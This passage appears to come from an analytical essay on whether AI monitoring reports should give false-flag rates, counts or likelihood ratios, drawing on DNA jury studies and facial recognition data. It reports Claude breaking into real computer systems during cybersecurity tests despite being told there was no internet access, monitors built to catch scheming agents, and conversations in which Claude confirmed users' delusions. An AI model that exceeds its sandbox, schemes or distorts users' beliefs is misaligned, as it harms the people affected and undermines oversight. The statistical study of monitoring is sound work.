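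Participants' answers also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Other participants had to write how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Half of them changed their odds by a factor of 1.5 or less after hearing about the match, although their own estimates of error implied a median factor of 98. Few people wrote numbers with more than two digits, so some of the apparent caution in older experiments may come from the way participants had to give their answers.

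People also let a small match probability reassure them about errors it doesn't cover. The expert said that the figures excluded laboratory mistakes and planted evidence, yet participants thought both were less likely when the match was stronger. In a 1995 experiment by Koehler and others, summarized by Kaye and colleagues, mock jurors who received only a match probability of one in a billion convicted twice as often as those who also received a laboratory error rate. Readers may similarly assume that a very low false-flag rate allows for software faults, unusual users and everything else that can go wrong.

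### Why estimates of the fallacies differ so much

In Thompson and Schumann's experiment, 22% of students who read a probability gave an answer consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy. In Nance and Morris's experiment, the figure was 0.3%. But in Thompson and Newman's experiment, 75% of those who received a match probability agreed that there was only one chance in a hundred, or in a million, that the evidence came from anyone else.

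The results probably differ mainly because the researchers measured the fallacy differently. Thompson and Schumann counted only students who answered exactly 98%. Nance and Morris's match probability was 0.0025%, so they counted only jurors who put the chance of guilt at exactly 99.9975%. A juror who believed the fallacy but wrote "99%" would not have been counted. Thompson and Newman showed people a false statement and asked whether it was a correct interpretation of the testimony. People are more likely to make the error when asked this way, because the statement sounded like what the expert had said. The true share of people who reason this way must depend on the situation, but it is probably well above 0.3% and below 75%.

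Participants did not realise that they were confused. They rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, but nearly half mistakenly agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people could have left it. An evaluator therefore can't find out whether a report is clear by asking readers whether they understood it.

### Jurors who heard both figures

The most realistic of these experiments gave every juror both a percentage and a count. Kaye and colleagues recruited 480 people who had turned up for jury service in Delaware but weren't needed. The recruits watched a 70-minute film of a bank robbery trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The main evidence was that mitochondrial DNA from two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's. Relatives in the maternal line share this kind of DNA, and it is much less distinctive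 than an ordinary DNA profile.

An FBI analyst testified that the test would exclude 99.98% of white people. Under cross-examination, he agreed that this left about six white men in the area. The defence's expert said the FBI should also have counted men whose DNA differed at a single point, since the FBI's own rules wouldn't exclude them. With those men included, the expert put the number at 57. The defence lawyer argued that the evidence was therefore worthless.

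After deliberating, 40% of the jurors agreed that the hair evidence was worthless because other people could have left the hairs. Kaye and colleagues mention some earlier studies that found this error, the defence attorney's fallacy, in 7% to 17% of people, although about two-thirds of the students in Thompson and Schumann's second experiment gave at least one answer that fitted it. Because all 480 jurors heard the same figures, we can't tell how much of the 40% was due to the counts and how much to the defence lawyer's argument. The prosecution avoided suggesting the prosecutor's fallacy, but Kaye and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that 16% of jurors committed it anyway.

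The jurors seem to have reasoned better in the recorded deliberations than in the questionnaire. Few argued that the match was irrelevant. More often they said the other matching men created a reasonable doubt, and then discussed how the DNA fitted with the rest of the evidence. When somebody raised the 57 men, another juror answered that this was "not 57 males of six foot tall, 170 pounds" with a scar. The judges in *Doheny* had hoped a jury would reason this way about their 26 men.

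Some jurors also questioned where the percentage came from. One said a sample of 5,000 people was too small for a country the size of the United States. Another worried that the town might have three large families who had lived there for centuries, in which case many local people could share the DNA. Almost a third of the jurors rejected the claim that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, although both experts' figures implied it. Kaye and colleagues think some of these jurors understood the figure but didn't trust it.

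Discussion raised the jurors' median estimate of the probability that the defendant was the robber from 80% to 90%. Of those who gave an estimate, 242 finally voted to convict and 216 to acquit. The robbery was invented and had no true culprit, so we can't tell whether they decided well. But being given a count didn't stop them from weighing the other evidence, at least when they discussed the case with seven other people.

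Cowley tested whether a judge's direction makes jurors more careful. Forty people read about the same burglary, and half of them opened an envelope with a direction to consider all possible explanations and to convict only if they were sure beyond reasonable doubt. Of the 20 who received the direction, 8 found the suspect guilty, compared with 12 of the 20 who didn't. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Ratings of guilt and of the strength of the evidence hardly differed. The direction didn't say how many people would match, so the experiment didn't test the guidance in *Doheny*, which gives jurors the number of possible sources and tells them to use the other evidence to choose between them. None of the other experiments described here tested that guidance either.

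### From jurors to readers of flags

These experiments were about matches with one suspect, and the results could be different for reports on AI monitoring. Jurors knew that somebody had committed the crime, but someone reading about a month's flags doesn't know whether there were any true cases. A reaction that is too sceptical in court could therefore be right for flags. A reader who sees only "about 1,000 false flags" will presumably react the same way whether the month had 100 true cases or 10,000, and will badly misjudge at least one of those months.

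Most readers of a monitoring report also have nobody to correct them. The Delaware jurors could hear two experts disagree, watch a lawyer turn a percentage into a count, and then talk it over. A manager who reads a summary without that help is more like the students in Thompson and Schumann's second experiment, most of whom accepted at least one of the two bad arguments.

On the other hand, it would be much easier to find out whether readers of flags decide well, because a researcher could score their decisions against known answers, which nobody can do with a verdict in a mock trial. The researcher could build a month of conversations in which the true cases are known, and describe it to one group with a rate, to another with an expected count, and to a third with natural frequencies. Each reader would estimate what share of the flags were false and how likely one particular flag was to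 be true, and choose which users to suspend or how many flags to have people check. The researcher could then count the innocent users they suspended and the true cases they missed.

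## False-alarm figures published for deployed AI systems

Police forces, universities and AI companies have all published figures about systems that flag people or conversations. A reader needs the number of items examined, the number of flags, and the number of flags that somebody checked and found false to work out how often such a system errs and how many of its flags are wrong. Few of these organisations publish all three numbers. Police forces that use facial recognition come closest, and their problem is also the most similar to DNA matching.

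### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police usually parks a van fitted with cameras in a busy street. Software compares each passing face with the faces on a watchlist and raises an alert when two are similar enough. Officers look at the alert and decide whether to stop the person. An alert is false if the person isn't the one on the watchlist.

In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reported that they could confirm as correct only 8 of 42 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials. News coverage turned this into a claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, while the Met said the software made an error on about 1 face in 1,000. The two figures are compatible because the critics divided by alerts and the Met divided by faces scanned. But the 81% figure counted every unconfirmed alert as false, which was not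 known. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 (64%) had been misidentified.

The software now makes far fewer errors per face. The Met's report on a year of use counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives this as a rate of 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000. A later Metropolitan Police press release, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports 12 false alerts for "last year", again out of more than three million faces.

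The error rate per alert can be estimated from arrests. Aaj TV's *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets* (2026) reports about 2,500 arrests from the start of 2024 to May 2026, or roughly 1,000 a year. If correct alerts equalled arrests, 12 false alerts in a year would be about 1% of all alerts. The true share is probably lower, because many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest.

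Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the faces seen, alerts and outcomes for each deployment, and separates alerts that officers confirmed from those they didn't. Six entries from December 2025 and early January 2026 total 116,308 faces and 55 alerts. Officers confirmed 52 alerts as true, listed three as true but unconfirmed, and recorded none as false. Only 14 of the 55 alerts led to arrests.

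Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, one year | Over 3 million | 12 | Roughly 1,000 or more | About 1 in 250,000 | About 1% or less |
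| Greater Manchester, six outings | 116,308 | 0 | 52, plus 3 unconfirmed | None recorded | 0% to 5% |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The station cameras' single false alert among 330,000 faces was unremarkable, and slightly below the 1.3 expected at the Met's rate. The false share reached 100% because the cameras found nobody on the watchlist. We can't tell from the published counts whether nobody on it walked past or the software missed them. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures "laughable". That is a fair comment on what the pilot achieved, but it isn't evidence that the software makes many mistakes.

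The two sides also use the same denominator for opposite purposes. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, compares "just 12 false alerts" with three million faces to show how small the number is. Big Brother Watch (2025) cited the three million as the number of people subjected to mass surveillance, and argued that the police weren't mainly finding serious wanted criminals. By that argument, even a correct alert can be a poor result. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, made a similar argument in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. She called on the Met to stop using the technology, and said that it couldn't prove its public safety claims without publishing the full costs. No improvement in the false-alert rate would address either critic's objections.

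Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people. The Met, quoted by the BBC, replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the proportion of scanned faces that belonged to black people. If it was half, and the false alerts were independent, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If it was a quarter, this would happen about 0.04% of the time, and ten alerts would be enough to show a problem. Readers therefore need the number of faces scanned in each group, and a larger number of errors would not replace it.

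### AI-text detection at universities

Turnitin, which sells software that checks students' papers for plagiarism, added a tool in April 2023 that estimates how much of a paper an AI wrote. It said the tool wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at a 1% rate, the tool could have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022 as partly written by AI. In August 2023 the university announced that it was switching the tool off. It also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the tool worked, and that such detectors might be biased against non-native English speakers.

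Vanderbilt's multiplication was correct, but the year it chose affects what share of the flags would have been false. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so students had written nearly all of those 75,000 papers without it, and almost every flag would have been false. A year later, with many students using AI, the tool might have wrongly flagged nearly as many papers, but they would have been a much smaller share of all the papers it flagged.

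Turnitin's rate also covered only papers in which the tool attributed at least 20% of the text to AI, while Vanderbilt's 750 were papers that the tool would label as containing any AI writing. Turnitin acknowledged in 2023 that low scores were less reliable and started marking them with an asterisk. The figure of 750 is therefore an upper limit for papers that meet the 20% threshold, if Turnitin's rate was right, but it may be too low for papers with any AI score.

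By April 2024 Turnitin had checked over 200 million papers and flagged about 22 million of them for AI writing. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written papers, about 1.8 million of those flags, or 8%, were false positives. A lecturer could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to talk to a student, but not as proof that the student used AI.

Several other American universities switched off Turnitin's detector. OpenAI had already withdrawn its own detector in July 2023, citing low accuracy. On OpenAI's test texts, it caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if one paper in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the papers it flagged would be human-written.

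### Alerts on OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the AI agents that its staff use to write code. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on the first five months of monitoring, which covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to IT Brief UK. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where an AI consistently pursues a hidden plan.

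Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. An alert on such a session may be correct, but it isn't evidence that agents misbehave in ordinary work. The total therefore mixes staged misbehaviour, real misbehaviour and false flags. If 600 alerts came from tests, 100 from real misbehaviour and 300 from harmless sessions, the false share would be 30% if the tests are counted as true cases and 75% if they are left out.

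The figures do set an upper limit on the false-flag rate, because false flags can't outnumber flags. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most 1 session in 20,000, so it wrongly flagged at most about that share. At the same rate, the invented deployment would have no more than 500 false flags a month from its 10 million conversations, half the number assumed so far.

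There were no top-level alerts in 20 million sessions, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 6.7 million sessions on the rate of such alerts, true or false. Setting a limit on scheming itself is harder because it requires the monitor's detection rate for scheming. If the monitor would catch half of the sessions in which an agent schemed, the limit would be about 1 in 3.3 million. An evaluator has to stage cases to measure the detection rate, since there have been no natural ones.

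OpenAI's one piece of evidence about detection was that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported. IT Brief UK called this one of the clearest claims in the disclosure. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten sessions and the monitor had flagged all ten, the detection rate would be at least 74%, with 95% confidence. With three sessions, the lower bound would be only 37%. Either figure would apply only to the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice.

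### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude, its AI model, had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake by the people running the tests had left the models connected. To look for other cases, Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1 in 52, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

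A first-stage flag marked a feature of a transcript, such as a web address, and was not an accusation. A transcript flagged for containing a web address usually does contain one, so dividing the four incidents by the 9.2 million flags does not show that 99.99996% of the flags were false. Similarly, a police list of everybody who owns a blue van can be accurate even though most of the owners are innocent.

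The flags were useful because they left fewer transcripts for the second stage to review. If Claude's review wrongly flagged 1 harmless transcript in 10,000, it would produce about 48,000 false flags from the full 481 million transcripts, but only 920 from the 9.2 million. Anthropic didn't say in its summary how many transcripts the second stage flagged before the list was narrowed to four incidents, so readers can't calculate what share of that stage's flags, which did indicate possible misbehaviour, were false. They also can't tell how many milder cases it found, because the company ruled out only others "of similar or worse severity".

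Even the number four depends on the unit. One incident consisted of four separate runs of the same test, all attacking the same target, so Anthropic's four incidents were seven runs. The rate depends much more on the population:

| What the runs are compared with | Share with a harmful incident |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 7 runs, or about 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,000 transcripts in the first search, from July | 6 runs, or about 1 in 23,500 |
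| A simulated copy of one incident, run with Claude Mythos 5 | Roughly 80% |

Many of the 481 million transcripts came from tests and training exercises unrelated to cybersecurity, where an incident of this kind was much less likely. The first search covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The simulation put the model in the situation that had led to the trouble, and two newer models behaved badly in it roughly 30% of the time. A figure of 1 in 69 million would therefore be a very misleading estimate of the model's tendency to behave this way, although it follows correctly from the published numbers.

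Press coverage emphasised the number of transcripts scanned, as in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic cited the same number as a sign that other serious incidents were unlikely to have escaped notice. The four rediscovered incidents support that claim only weakly, since four successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%.

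### 1,197 flags in contractors' conversations

Anthropic also pays people, through outside companies, to talk to its models and judge the answers. For its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million of these past exchanges for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff sorted them by origin.

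| Origin of the flagged transcript | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | 30, apparently from this group, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful contained information that could serve both good and bad ends.

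The false share is close to zero or close to 100%, depending on what a flag is taken to mean. If it means that a transcript contains harmful biological content, then a flag on a red-teamer's request for help with a pathogen is correct. If it means that somebody was trying to build a weapon, all 62 of the unexplained flags appear to be false. The monitor screened for content, but the company wanted to know about misuse, so staff had to read the conversations to identify it.

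Reading all 62 eliminated sampling error for that group, so the only remaining source of error is a reader's misjudgment. The result for the red-teaming group is less certain. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, finding no misuse in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 cases in the whole group. Most of those cases would have to involve red-teamers with bad intentions, which is implausible for other reasons, but the sample alone can't rule it out.

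The 62 unexplained flags amount to 1 for every 2.1 million exchanges, a very low false-alarm rate even if all of them were false. The rate per conversation would be higher, because one conversation can contain many exchanges. A low flag rate doesn't show how much the review missed, as with the quality gate that passed all 100 coffee-order conversations.

Anthropic concluded that real-world risk was very unlikely to have increased, partly because most of the conversations were short. The Next Web's headline gave the number of exchanges, 133 million, but not the number that needed an explanation, which was 62.

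### Harms found in 1 conversation in 6,000

Anthropic's researchers have also used language models to estimate how common a problem is, rather than to find individual offenders. Nobody acts on a single flag in these studies, but false flags count toward the estimate.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, adopt someone else's value judgements, or act in ways that don't fit their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for reality distortion, for example, could mean that Claude had confirmed a user's delusion about a government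 plot.

Anthropic put the rate of severe cases at 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. As a hypothetical example, if the two models together wrongly rated 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe on each measure, there would be about 150 false flags per measure among 1.5 million conversations.

| Severe potential for | Published rate | Flags in 1.5 million | False flags at 1 in 10,000 | False share |
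|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1,150 | 150 | 13% |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | About 710 | 150 | 21% |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 150 | 60% |

The error rate is the same in every row, but it affects the rarest finding far more. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 6,000, the models would have produced all 250 flags in the last row even if no conversation had the problem. False flags affect the study's findings about common problems much less. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would hardly change that figure.

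Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ones, and over 95% fell within one level of the human's choice. That is good evidence that the model generally applied the scale correctly, but it can't establish a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000, because a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take about 30,000 harmless conversations, with the model rating none of them severe.

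Missed conversations matter less here than false flags. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with at least moderate signs of a problem, so the ones it missed might make the published rates about a tenth too low. By comparison, a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 would make the rate for actions two and a half times too high.

The study's margins of error don't account for false flags. Sharma and colleagues give a rate of 0.018% for distorted actions that had apparently happened, not just potential ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016% to 0.021%. The interval is narrow because the sample was huge, and it accounts only for chance in which conversations the researchers sampled. Subtracting a false-flag rate of 0.01% would leave 0.008%, far below the interval.

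The researchers turned their rates into counts for an imagined chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. They estimated that about 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs, a figure The Decoder repeated in its news report. About 10,000 of the 76,000 would be false flags at the hypothetical rate, but the larger uncertainty is whether another chatbot's users resemble Claude's.

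Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* contains a different error. It gives the correct figure, 1 conversation in 1,300, but says these conversations "led to reality distortion". They were flagged because they could distort someone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found signs that this had happened in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, which they regard as a minimum because users often don't come back to report what they did.

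### Bans, appeals and reversals

For individual users, the most serious flag is one that gets their account banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Two percentages calculated from these figures could be mistaken for the share of bans that were false.

Dividing the 42,000 reversals by the 398,000 appeals gives 10.6%. That would be the share of all bans that were wrong if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned and the reviewers got every appeal right. But people choose whether to appeal. Someone banned for no reason has more cause to appeal than a spammer who can open another account, which would make 10.6% too high. Organised abusers, however, may appeal routinely, which would make it too low.

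Dividing the 42,000 by all 11.4 million bans gives 0.37%. This assumes that the 96.5% of bans without an appeal were all correct, but some wrongly banned users will have given up, never seen the notice or switched to another company's AI.

The false share could differ quite a lot from both numbers. The assumptions about users and reviewers in the table below are invented, including the assumption that no reviewer restores an account that deserved its ban.

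| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongly banned accounts | False share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 20% | 100% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

All four rows fit the published figures. A ban and the decision on its appeal can also fall in different reporting periods, since someone banned in December may appeal in January and someone banned in June may still be waiting for an answer. To find the share of bans that were mistaken, Anthropic would need to re-examine a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed.

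Anthropic's total for banned accounts also combines bans for breaking its terms of service with bans for using Claude from a country where it isn't available, so a ban doesn't always mean that a monitor caught someone misusing Claude. A mistake about a user's location is a different kind of error from misreading a conversation. On the same page, however, Anthropic separates its reports of child sexual abuse material by method. In 12,614 cases the software matched a file with a known image, and in 2,018 a classifier judged that a new image was abusive. The two methods can have very different error rates, so readers learn more from the split than they would from the total.

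In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts, about an eighth as many. If the share of mistaken bans stayed the same, the number of people who wrongly lost their accounts also rose nearly eightfold. But the increase could have come from user growth, a wave of fake accounts, stricter enforcement of regional limits or a monitor that makes more mistakes, and the cause can't be identified from the total number of bans.

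## Whether a report should give a rate, a count or both

The Court of Appeal chose a count for jurors. A simple argument suggests that evaluators should choose one for readers of monitoring reports:

1. Readers have to judge a whole deployment, not a single conversation.
2. They can easily mistake a small false-flag rate for the chance that a given flag is false.
3. A count prevents that mistake.
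4. The report should therefore give the expected number of false flags.

### Testing the argument

A regulator judges a whole deployment, but an employee deciding whether to suspend the user behind one flag judges a single case. Jurors also judge a single case, yet the court gave them a count. That worked because exactly one person left the stain. An employee who hears "1,000 false flags a month" can't tell how likely one flag is to be false without also knowing the number of true flags.

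There is good evidence that people misread small rates. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, three-quarters of those who received a match probability misread it, and a false-flag rate is just as easy to misread.

Readers won't mistake a count of 1,000 false flags for the probability that a flag is false, but they can make that mistake when the count is below one. For example, the company whose AI agent carries out 500 tasks a month expects 0.05 false flags a month. When a flag appears, a manager may well conclude that it has a 5% chance of being false. But if the agent misbehaves in 1 task in 10,000 and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, the expected number of true flags is 0.04 a month, so the chance that a flag is false is 0.05 out of 0.09, or 56%. A company this small should report the 45% chance of at least one false flag in a year and have somebody read every flag.

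Even if readers do make the mistake and a count does prevent it, an evaluator can prevent it more directly by telling them the chance that a flag is false. For example, the evaluator could have staff read 200 flags and report that 185 were false. The court didn't have this option, because *Doheny* leaves the chance that the defendant left the stain to the jury.

The count still adds information about scale, because the false share is about 93% both in a month with 13 false flags out of 14 and in one with 1,000 out of 1,080. So the argument is a good reason to include the count, but not to leave out the rate or the false share.

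### Objections to counts

A count grows with use, so it can make a good monitor look worse than a bad one. Suppose a smaller company has 100,000 conversations a month and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. It will have about 100 false flags a month, a tenth as many as the invented deployment, although its monitor has ten times the error rate. The count is still worth publishing as a measure of harm, because the larger company does flag ten times as many harmless conversations, and its size doesn't make this less annoying for the users. But the count would be a poor basis for regulation, because a company could meet a limit on false flags by switching the monitor off for half its traffic, and would then miss half the true cases it used to catch.

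Whoever writes the report can make a count look better by choosing the period it covers, or a rate look better by choosing its unit. The company should fix both the period and the unit before it sees the results and keep them the same from one report to the next.

A more serious worry is that readers will dismiss every flag, as 40% of the Delaware jurors dismissed the hair evidence. The court's model direction guards against this by pointing jurors to the other evidence. A monitoring report can likewise add that about 80 of the flags are probably true and that somebody has to read each flagged conversation to find out whether its flag is true. Researchers have not yet tested whether adding this keeps readers from dismissing every flag.

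Counts of false flags also leave out missed cases, and this can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose the company makes its monitor stricter about what it flags, in a month with 100 true cases:

| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 100 |
| True flags | 80 | 20 |
| False share of flags | 93% | 83% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
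| Missed cases | 20 | 80 |

If the company published only the false-flag rate, the number of false flags and the false share, readers would think the monitor had improved, even though it now misses four times as many cases. The objection therefore applies to all three figures, and publishing the detection rate with them would answer it.

Finally, readers need the total number of flags as well as the count to work out the chance that any one flag is false. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the company always knows the total and has no good reason to leave it out.

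### What a rate does better

Someone choosing between monitors needs rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 items, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless. It measured each model's miss rate (the share of misbehaviour it overlooks) and its false alarm rate. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

The share of flags that are false would be a poor way to report such a test, because it depends on how common misbehaviour is as well as on the monitor's error rates. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. On the 3,010 items it would raise 1,219 flags, of which 15, or 1.2%, would be false. With the same error rates, in a month with 100 true cases among 10 million conversations, it would raise about 100,000 false flags and 80 true ones, so 99.9% of its flags would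 be false.

However, the test is too small to show whether a monitor is good enough for a deployment of that size. By the rule of three, a monitor that wrongly flagged none of the 1,505 harmless items could still have a false-flag rate of 1 in 500, which would mean 20,000 false flags a month.

A false-flag rate can also separate monitors that look equal on other measures. Flynt found that models with identical accuracy in their final verdicts on employees differed about a hundredfold in how often they flagged records from before any employee had become a threat. A security team would find some of those models unusable but could not tell which from the accuracy score alone.

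Choosing a threshold requires counts as well as rates. Moving from the stricter threshold in the table above to the current one raises the detection rate from 20% to 80% and multiplies the false-flag rate by ten. To judge whether the change is worthwhile, the company needs to know that it catches 60 more true cases but adds 900 false flags, or 15 wasted reviews for each extra case caught. In a month with 10,000 true cases, the same change would catch 6,000 more and add about the same 900 false flags, which would make the decision easy.

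### Likelihood ratios

Many forensic statisticians would rather give the jury a likelihood ratio than a match probability or a count. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. For a flag in the invented deployment, the ratio is 8,000, which is the detection rate divided by the false-flag rate.

Puch-Solis and colleagues defend the likelihood ratio as a matter of simple logic. Evidence that fits guilt may also fit innocence, so nobody can weigh it without asking how probable it is on each assumption. Using the ratio also lets experts confine themselves to the evidence and leave the verdict to the jury, and unlike a match probability, it works for mixed DNA samples. Some experts have continued to present ratios in court despite *Doheny*.

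In AI monitoring, the ratio has another advantage: it can describe an individual flag. Many monitors score each conversation and flag those above a threshold. A very high score might be 50,000 times as probable for a true case as for a harmless conversation, and a score just above the threshold only 500 times as probable. In a month with 100 true cases, a conversation with the very high score would have a 33% chance of being a true case, and one just above the threshold would have a 0.5% chance. A figure for the whole month does not show this difference.

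The main objection is that most people don't understand likelihood ratios. In February 1996 Koehler gave 256 people who were eligible for jury service a summary of a rape case in which the defendant's DNA matched. They read about the match in one of three wordings:

| What they read | Average estimate that he was the source | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 100 would have this profile | 65% | 21% |
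| The match is 100 times more likely if he is the source | 75% | 35% |
| Given the match, he is 100 times more likely to be the source than not | 80% | 41% |

The second row is a likelihood ratio. The third is a statement about the defendant, which an expert can't make from the DNA alone. Participants responded to these two wordings in much the same way, and Koehler concluded that people treat the ratio as the odds that the defendant is the source. Half the participants read 1,000 instead of 100, which made no difference to their answers.

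The experiment doesn't show that the ratio led people further from the truth, though Koehler may be right about the confusion. The victim in the story was "pretty sure" that she recognised the defendant. Someone who began with a 30% suspicion should have ended at 98% after a match with a ratio of 100, unless they had serious doubts about the laboratory. By that calculation, the people who read the ratio came closer to the truth than those who read the frequency.

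Koehler's article has better evidence of confusion elsewhere. The director of a Texas DNA laboratory testified in a paternity case that the defendant was 14,961 times more likely to be the father than a random man. The figure was actually a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the match was if he was the father. Koehler also cites a study in which 77% of college students mixed up the two kinds of statement. If an expert can make this mistake under oath, so can a manager skimming a monthly report. In a month with 100 true cases, the odds are about 12 to 1 that a flagged AI did not deceive the user, even though "This flag is 8,000 times more likely if the AI deceived the user" sounds close to proof.

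Putting the ratio into words makes this worse. Puch-Solis and colleagues reproduce a scale, endorsed by an association of forensic laboratories in 2009, on which a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support". The invented monitor's ratio is 8,000, so every flag would count as strong support for deception, even though 93% of the month's flags were false. The ratio can also rise when the monitor misses more cases. At the stricter threshold, where it misses 80 cases out of 100, the ratio rises from 8,000 to 20,000.

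One response is to train readers. *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, by Aitken, Roberts and Jackson, aims to teach lawyers and expert witnesses enough probability to use and question such figures. A company could teach its reviewers to combine a likelihood ratio with other information, such as a complaint from the user. It can't teach everyone who reads its public reports, so the ratio belongs in the reviewers' software and the technical appendix.

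### Which readers need which figures

| Reader | Question | Most useful figures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reviewing one flag | Did this conversation contain the misbehaviour? | The share of similar flags that proved false |
| A team planning review work | How many flags will we have to read? | The expected total of true and false flags, with a range |
| An evaluator comparing monitors | Which one makes fewer errors? | False-flag rate and detection rate on the same test |
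| A regulator or member of the public | How many people does the monitor wrongly flag, and what does it find or miss? | Total, false and confirmed flags over a fixed period, users penalised, and the detection rate |

A team that planned its staffing from only the expected number of false flags could hire far too few people. At ten minutes a flag, 1,080 flags take 180 hours to read, but the roughly 9,000 flags in a month with 10,000 true cases take about 1,500 hours.

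Telling a reviewer that 93% of similar flags were false helps them avoid jumping to conclusions, but it may also encourage them to skim. This effect matters most when the company is using the reviewer's answers to measure the monitor. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such reviewers ideally see neither the monitor's verdicts nor what the researchers expect to find. But a reviewer deciding whether to suspend somebody should have that percentage.

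An evaluator's needs also depend on what they want to claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of looking for cases in which a coding agent deleted a database. These are rare enough for people to check every flag by hand, so the evaluator should concentrate on not missing any cases. False flags take time to check but don't affect the conclusion. If the evaluator wants to show that a behaviour makes an agent more likely to fail, missed cases and false flags can both bias the result, and checking a handful of flags isn't enough.

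A public statement should contain the few numbers its readers can use, with the rest in an appendix. Jurors at O. J. Simpson's trial heard too many. According to Koehler, one witness gave them at least 76 different frequencies for blood stains in a single afternoon, ranging from 1 in 1 to 1 in 1 trillion.

### A specimen statement

For the invented deployment, a public statement might read:

> In November 2026, the monitor examined 10 million conversations and flagged 1,080 for possible deception. Based on earlier tests, the company expected about 1,000 false flags (850 to 1,160), or 1 for every 10,000 harmless conversations. Staff read a random sample of 200 flagged conversations and found deception in 15. The company therefore estimates that 50 to 130 of the 1,080 flags were correct. A flag is a reason to read a conversation and does not prove deception. Nobody knows how many deceptive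 conversations the monitor missed. It caught 80 of 100 that staff staged, but real ones may be harder to detect. The ranges are 95% intervals and assume that false flags do not come in groups.

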